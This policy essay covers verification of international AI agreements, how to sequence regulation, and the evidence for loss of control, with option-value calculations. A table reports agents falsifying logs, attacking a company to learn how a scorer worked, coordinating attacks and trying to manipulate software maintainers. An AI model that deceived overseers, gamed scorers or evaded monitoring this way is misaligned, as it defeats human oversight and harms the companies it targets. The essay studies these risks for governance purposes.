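A state that wants to know whether its rival is keeping an agreement has to check whether the rival has declared all its large data centres, whether it uses them only for what it reports, and whether those reported uses are allowed. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a state that wants to cheat will do so wherever checking is hardest, so a verification system is only about as good as its weakest part.

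States can find large facilities from outside. Satellites can photograph buildings and, with infrared cameras, detect the heat they give off. Intelligence agencies can also use intercepted messages and human sources. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 top chips is hard to hide and that agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A photograph of a data centre, however detailed, does not show what its chips are computing.

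**Inspectors on site** can count chips, look for hidden rooms and question staff. They can also check a training run. The developer declares its code, data and results, and the inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of the run to see whether they get roughly the same results. This would reveal many false reports, but not a second, undeclared run. To find one, inspectors could compare the chips' measured power use with what the declared work should need.

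Developers will not hand their code to a rival, so the repeat runs would take place on a small cluster. The inspectors would supply and secure the machines so that the developer could not rig the result, while the developer would control everything that left the room so that the inspectors could take away little more than a verdict. The power readings are still imprecise, and Baker and colleagues say researchers have not solved the problem of developers who design data to fool the check.

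**Devices on or beside the chips** would give more complete information. A chip could keep a signed record of its own work, or a tap could copy a sample of the data passing between chips. The flexHEG processor is one example. Records from existing chips would be hard to trust, however. Intel counted 55 security flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's relevant technologies, and a flaw built into hardware often cannot be repaired. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million AI chips would cost $120 billion. External taps avoid some of that expense, but the best ones would need new networking hardware, and full coverage could require millions of devices.

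Nobody can yet check whether a developer has deleted every copy of a model. This is the most important gap in verification, and Barnett calls it an unsolved problem. Stored data takes up so little space that Baker and colleagues account for the use of chips instead. An agreement should also account for chip use and avoid any promise that depends on deletion.

Small-scale computing is another gap. Baker and colleagues consider only activities that use thousands of chips for months, while enforcing the draft halt would require finding clusters of just over 16 chips. Their study therefore offers more support for rules on the largest training runs, as in a conditional treaty, than for a complete halt.

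One proposal for checking compliance has six largely independent layers: security features in chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblowers, interviews, and national intelligence. If each independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. But the first three layers need much more research, so an agreement signed soon would rely mostly on the last three, which depend on people. With the same odds, those three would miss one violation in eight if they were independent. However, a state could defeat all three together by using a small, loyal and closely watched team, in which case the chance of missing the violation would be closer to one half.

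Compliance checks that rely on people are most useful now, while frontier projects still need large teams. OpenAI credited 287 of its own people on GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 on Gemini. While teams are still large, engineers could develop the devices that would have to replace these checks.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Supporters of an AI agreement often point to START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. It limited each side to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The two sides exchanged the coordinates of their weapons sites, promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, and shared most of the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. Inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years.

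This precedent answers some common objections. Bitter rivals let each other's inspectors into their most sensitive sites. They also shared the locations of their nuclear weapons, even though the lists could have served as targets, so states could conceivably share a list of data centres. The treaty's mix of declarations, visits and each side's own intelligence would suit large data centres fairly well.

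AI chips differ from missiles in more important ways. Missile inspectors mainly had to count and measure objects, and an extra missile was a violation wherever it was. The legality of an AI chip may depend on the program it is running, so inspectors would have to check how chips are used as well as count them. Governments owned the missiles, whereas most AI chips belong to companies and process their customers' private data. In this respect, they are more like the chemical factories covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States had to pass a separate law to bring its private industry into line with that treaty.

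START could also tolerate a little cheating, because sixty hidden warheads would have been 1% of the permitted number and would hardly have changed the balance. A single hidden AI project could be fatal if it produced an uncontrollable superintelligence. Verification would therefore have to be far more reliable than it was for START, but the methods are far less developed. Better algorithms also keep making a fixed amount of compute more dangerous, whereas the danger from a fixed number of warheads stayed much the same.

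START took nine years of intermittent negotiation, even though only the United States and the Soviet Union had to agree. If new generations of AI models keep arriving every few months, a negotiation of that length would end long after the models it was meant to prevent had been built.

### Agreements drafted for use after a crisis

Chatham House proposes to shorten the wait by drafting agreements now and signing them once a crisis creates the will to adopt them. It argues that crises seldom produce new forms of governance and more often speed up existing ones. Baker and colleagues likewise cite two shocks that led to quick and deep cooperation: the Cuban missile crisis, after which enemies cooperated, and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

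States must already agree on the main structure of such a draft, including the key duties, the wording and, in general terms, how to enforce it. The draft must come in separate parts that states can combine and amend to fit the crisis that occurs. States must also be ready to carry it out through existing bodies, because building a new one would take too long. Red lines agreed in advance could trigger particular parts, such as a duty to share information about a threat.

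The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of chemicals used in refrigeration, is a model for an AI agreement. An American-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to adopt it. The example is encouraging, but an AI agreement would be harder to reach. Kigali amended the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that nearly every country had already joined, and manufacturers had substitutes for many of the chemicals. There is no similar AI treaty to amend, and a country that gave up frontier AI would have no equal substitute.

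A draft agreement kept in reserve for a crisis could become obsolete, so it should specify who sets any compute limit and leave the number blank. In RAND's crisis exercise, players spent much of their time unsure whether China or a rogue AI had attacked them. If that happened in a real crisis, leaders might be preparing for war when they were supposed to sign. The draft's immediate measures should therefore be ones that make sense whoever is to blame, such as exchanging technical evidence, isolating compromised data centres and admitting a joint team of investigators.

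American and Chinese officials could start drafting those parts in the dialogue they announced in September. Neither government is ready to accept a limit on its own AI development, and this work would not require one. The officials could also rehearse the plan over the incident channel to test whether calls are answered.

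## Which measures should come first

Governments can't adopt every measure at once because they employ few people who understand frontier AI and legislatures have little time. The order matters because an early measure can make a later one easier or block it. People who agree that loss of control is a serious danger still disagree about which measures should come first. Some would begin with light measures that could pass now, and others would begin with strong measures while those can still work.

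### What a RAND panel thought promising

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, RAND, March 2026) compares the options most directly. It reports a Delphi study in which 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy evaluated 11 categories of measures over three online rounds in January and February 2025. In a Delphi study, experts usually see a summary of the group's answers after each round and can revise their own.

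The panel was not very optimistic about any of the 11 categories, but it found two most promising: incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors came last. The panel reached no clear verdict on whether most categories were desirable or feasible, and by the last round it had become more sceptical that most were feasible. It also thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating on measures that don't need the federal government. They also recommend well-designed disclosure programmes and safe harbours, which protect researchers from legal trouble when they look for dangers in a company's models.

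A panel of 24 can show which arguments experts find persuasive, but it is a poor way to estimate how many experts hold a view. If 14 of 24 randomly chosen experts favoured a measure, the share among all experts could plausibly be from 39% to 76%. Researchers also usually don't choose Delphi panels at random, which adds an error nobody can calculate.

The ranking also combines two questions, whether a measure would help and whether anyone would adopt it. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about effectiveness and technical feasibility, and they thought a wide range of measures would work. This is compatible with the ranking, because an audit can be technically easy but have no political chance of being adopted. European experts made a similar distinction in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a Delphi study by Ojanen, Anttila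 and colleagues, when they rated global AI governance highly desirable but improbable.

Political feasibility can change quickly. Congress still hasn't passed a comprehensive law, as RAND's panel expected. But Illinois made audits mandatory in July 2026 after an almost unanimous vote, although the panel had rated mandatory audits among the least promising categories. The panel also gave its ratings more than a year before the break-ins of that summer. Its ranking is more useful for guessing which measures will meet resistance than for deciding which ones are desirable.

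### Losses that nobody can reverse

The case for acting early and strongly is that some mistakes are permanent. A dangerous model can't be recalled once its weights are public, and Barnett rates several other ways of losing control over AI development as almost impossible to reverse. He adds that nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, how to predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, or how to tell whether a system could build a catastrophically dangerous successor on its own. Governments might recognize such a point only after passing it, so he advises them to act before the signals are clear.

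A government can safely wait for a warning only if the warning will leave enough time to prepare. Suppose a chip register takes three years to build, and the point of no return is equally likely to come at any time in the next ten years. If the government starts now, there is a 30% chance that the register will be too late. If it starts in two years, the chance is 50%. If it waits for a warning that comes one year before the point of no return, it will finish the register two years too late.

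In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) agree that preparation takes years, because governments have to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. They also think institutions are bad at recognising rapid growth. For more than a decade, the International Energy Agency repeatedly predicted that solar power would level off, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year.

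But the two lawyers draw a different conclusion about strict rules. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that personal computers made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed. Regulation is also harder to change than people expect, so a mistaken rule may last. This is a real drawback, although a legislature can at least repeal a bad law.

Radical optionality is a proposal to avoid overregulation for now and spend heavily on the government's ability to regulate later. Bullock (2026) gives top priority to reporting requirements, transparency rules, whistleblower protection and easier hiring. He notes that Britain's AI Security Institute gets ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

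Barnett would support all of that, but also wants location-locked chips and limits on sales to small buyers. He considers the costs relatively small, but they would fall partly on chip makers and their customers, whereas Winter and Bullock want the burden on AI companies to be negligible. Neither programme suits someone who expects an AI takeover within a year, which Paul Christiano thinks possible. That person has reason to want limits now, because a register that takes three years to build would come too late.

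### How strong the evidence is

A government that acts too strongly on weak evidence can waste money and neglect other dangers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) is the most systematic review of the evidence. It covers 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. For each study, three raters judged whether the test measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory.

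The review found six of the eight properties "weakly plausible" and none highly plausible. "Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and the direction in which it points, not a probability, so it does not mean "unlikely". The review excludes passive loss of control.

The review covers AI systems available up to mid-2025, and its search for studies ended in August 2025, so it leaves out the incidents of summer 2026. The last column of the table below compares the review's findings with those incidents.

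| Property | Judgement in the review | What the summer of 2026 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Some OpenAI agents falsified logs |
| Exploiting flaws in how success is scored | Weakly plausible | Agents attacked a company to learn how a scorer worked |
| Acting autonomously towards goals | Weakly plausible | Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | Models in British tests tried to manipulate software maintainers |
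| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Little, since the agents were not trying to survive |
| Pursuing the wrong goal after training | Weakly plausible, from one study | Unclear |
| Copying itself to new machines | Speculative, because two studies conflict | Nothing direct |
| Awareness of its own situation | Weakly implausible | Mixed, since models misjudged both a scorer and real targets |

The main weakness of the older studies is that none earned the top score for realism. These incidents address that weakness because the agents attacked real companies, though during hacking exercises. Incidents are still weaker evidence than experiments in one respect, because nobody controlled the conditions. Anthropic partly made up for this by replaying its own cases.

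The finding against situational awareness already looks doubtful, because the property includes recognising a test, which Claude 4.6, a later model, often appeared to do. According to the review, this judgement is the most sensitive to how strictly raters score the studies. With stricter scoring, six of the eight properties would drop to or stay at "speculative". With more generous scoring, autonomous action and strategic deception would become highly plausible.

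Uuk and colleagues warn that regulators who overestimate the risk of losing control of AI may neglect harms that are easier to measure, while underestimating it may let safeguards fall behind what AI can do. The review recommends steady investment in better tests, some of which would also help against misuse. For example, a test of a model's ability to copy itself is useful whether the model acts on its own or for a criminal.

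Uuk and Koivula work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so they have no obvious motive to play down the danger. They also point out that strong evidence on the most dangerous properties may be impossible to get, because responsible researchers won't let a model actually escape. A government that insisted on such evidence might get it only from a disaster. But weak evidence can't justify every restriction, because then no result could count against one.

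### The value of keeping an option open

An example with invented numbers makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose a measure such as a chip register costs 1 unit, and being able to restrain AI development when necessary is worth 100. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that a government will one day need to do this, and a 40% chance that without the measure it would have lost the ability by then. The expected gain is 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 2, twice the measure's cost.

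| Change to one input | Expected gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| 1% chance of needing restraint | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 20% chance of needing restraint | 8 | 7 |
| 10% chance of losing the ability | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Measure works only half the time | 1 | 0 |
| Measure costs 5 | 2 | −3 |
| Ability is worth 10,000 | 200 | 199 |

People differ most about the chance of needing restraint. Those who regard AI as a normal technology put it near zero. Others might point to a survey described by MIT Sloan, in which experts gave each of five kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe, even with pragmatic safeguards. The survey's researchers caution against adding these figures because the categories overlap.

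The chance of losing the ability is also disputed. Barnett thinks it is high because chips are spreading and training methods are improving. A sceptic could reply that large data centres still hold most of the computing power, and that a frightened government could find them quickly. The value of the ability depends partly on what other countries do. If American developers stopped while Chinese ones carried on, stopping might gain only a few months.

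Multiplying the two average probabilities can also understate the expected gain. If AI advances fast, governments are more likely to need restraint and more likely to have lost the ability to impose it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI advances fast, in which case the chance of needing restraint is 9% and the chance of having lost the ability is 70%. If AI advances slowly, the chances are 1% and 10%. The averages are still 5% and 40%, but the expected gain rises from 2 to 3.2.

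The table leaves out the harm from officials misusing new powers. Bullock concedes that libertarians see a risk that officials who gain such powers may start imagining problems to use them on. If the register made needless restraint 2 percentage points more likely, and the loss from needless restraint were 50, the expected loss would be 1, which would cancel the whole net gain in the original example.

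Winter and Bullock make a bolder version of the calculation, arguing that even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money, a 5% chance of some positive impact would justify it a thousand times over. That is true only if the impact is enormous. With a 5% chance of success, the benefit must be 20 times the cost to break even, and 20,000 times the cost to repay it a thousandfold. They also treat money as the main constraint, when expert staff are scarcer.

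If the calculation includes the risk of extinction, almost any precaution seems worthwhile, including a permanent ban. Winter and Bullock argue in response that the benefits of AI could be just as vast, for example if it prevented a nuclear war or a pandemic. This is a serious objection to a halt, which would delay those benefits, but a much weaker one to a register, which would delay hardly anything. The option calculation therefore supports building the ability to restrain AI more clearly than it supports using that ability.

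### Do light measures lead to stronger ones?

Starting with light measures makes more sense if they make stronger ones easier to adopt later. Fire safety is an encouraging precedent. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recounts that American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896. Its codes gain legal force only when state and local governments adopt them. Governments almost always do, because insurers grade each community on how rigorously it enforces the codes and base their prices on that grade.

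*Incentives or Obligations?* (Fryc) describes how American states write voluntary AI standards into legal requirements, including a risk framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2026) calls private standards the most promising "second-best" approach, given that ideal governance is out of reach. California may also be moving from lighter measures to stricter ones. It began with a disclosure law, SB 53, and its legislature now has a bill to limit the pace of AI development. But that bill may be more a response to the summer's break-ins than a result of SB 53.

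Opponents of licensing fear this progression. The June order on voluntary testing disclaimed any compulsory licence, yet ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to impose one on two Anthropic models. The order didn't cause this, but the episode shows that a promise in one voluntary scheme doesn't restrain other officials. A statute that defines when the government may require a licence would better protect companies that fear licensing.

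Light measures can also take the place of stronger ones. A voluntary promise may satisfy the public while changing little. The September accord carries this danger because it has no penalties. NTIA, the US agency for telecommunications policy, reported a concern that relying too much on voluntary standards would give companies too little reason to comply, as in cybersecurity. It concluded that compelling companies to comply would take separate legal requirements.

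A weak federal law could do more lasting damage by overriding stronger state laws. Roll Call reported a safety group's complaint that the House draft, which would override state laws for three years, did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". If a new generation of models arrives every four months, nine generations would arrive in that time.

The usual argument for an override is that companies face too many different state laws. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) count more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, on subjects as varied as deepfakes, biased decisions and rogue AI. Almost 150 became law. But the House draft spares state laws on the use of AI, so many deepfake laws might survive, while it would override the states' frontier laws, which bear most directly on loss of control.

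Athena Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the Democrats' midterm victory could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end this patchwork. If Congress does override state laws, it could delay the override until the federal rules are in force and limit it to the subjects those rules cover. States would then keep their protections during the years it can take to staff an agency.

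Governments can also keep a light measure from replacing a stronger one by writing the stronger one into it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) discusses "if-then" rules, under which a dangerous capability triggers a response that officials have already agreed on. Nobody has to predict when the capability will appear, but governments need to decide well beforehand who will act, and with what authority and resources. Dutch flood protection similarly relies on monitoring and adapting.

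The September accord could work this way if its signatories agreed that another attack on an outside company would make independent audits compulsory. Britain, which is putting international principles before a domestic bill, could attach the same kind of trigger to its principles. A trigger is useful only if people can observe it, so Barnett's warning about invisible points of no return still applies. An attack on a real company is easy to observe, but some harm will already have occurred by then.

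### What companies and civil society can do meanwhile

Some measures don't need a government. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, published by RAND in June 2026, Cibralic, Predd and Girven argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time. They base their proposals on earlier research, interviews with practitioners and five crisis exercises, and divide the work into three roles.

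The first role is managing risks at companies that build or use AI. Developers and cloud companies could keep separate risk teams, set up formal channels for warnings, and document why they consider their systems safe. Smaller users of AI could name a responsible executive, list where they use it, and write procedures for people to override it. The second role is rewarding safety through purchasing, investment and insurance. The third is supporting society through disruption from AI, for example by retraining workers, with help from employers, unions, charities and professional bodies.

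The first role would help most with loss of control, because an agreed route for warnings could save hours after an escape. The list of AI uses is relevant to passive loss of control, since an organisation can't tell that it has become dependent on AI unless someone has recorded where it uses AI.

Insurance is less certain to help. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI policies in ways that make companies safer. A post from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says that insurers could do a lot to reduce harm, but that many conditions would have to be met. CSIS reports that insurers are pulling back from covering AI.

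Even a willing insurer has little reason to care about damage above the policy limit. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, a 1% chance of a disaster costs the insurer $10 million on average, whether the disaster does $1 billion or $1 trillion of damage. Insurers might therefore encourage better isolation of tests but would have no financial reason to pay for protection against a much larger catastrophe.

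*Beyond Regulation* argues that RAND's proposals rely too heavily on companies that use AI and on voluntary corporate governance. This criticism is fair for loss of control, because a hospital that buys a chatbot can't inspect the developer's unreleased models. A bank or cloud company that spends heavily on AI has more influence. When it next renews a contract, it could require the developer to isolate dangerous tests and admit outside evaluators.
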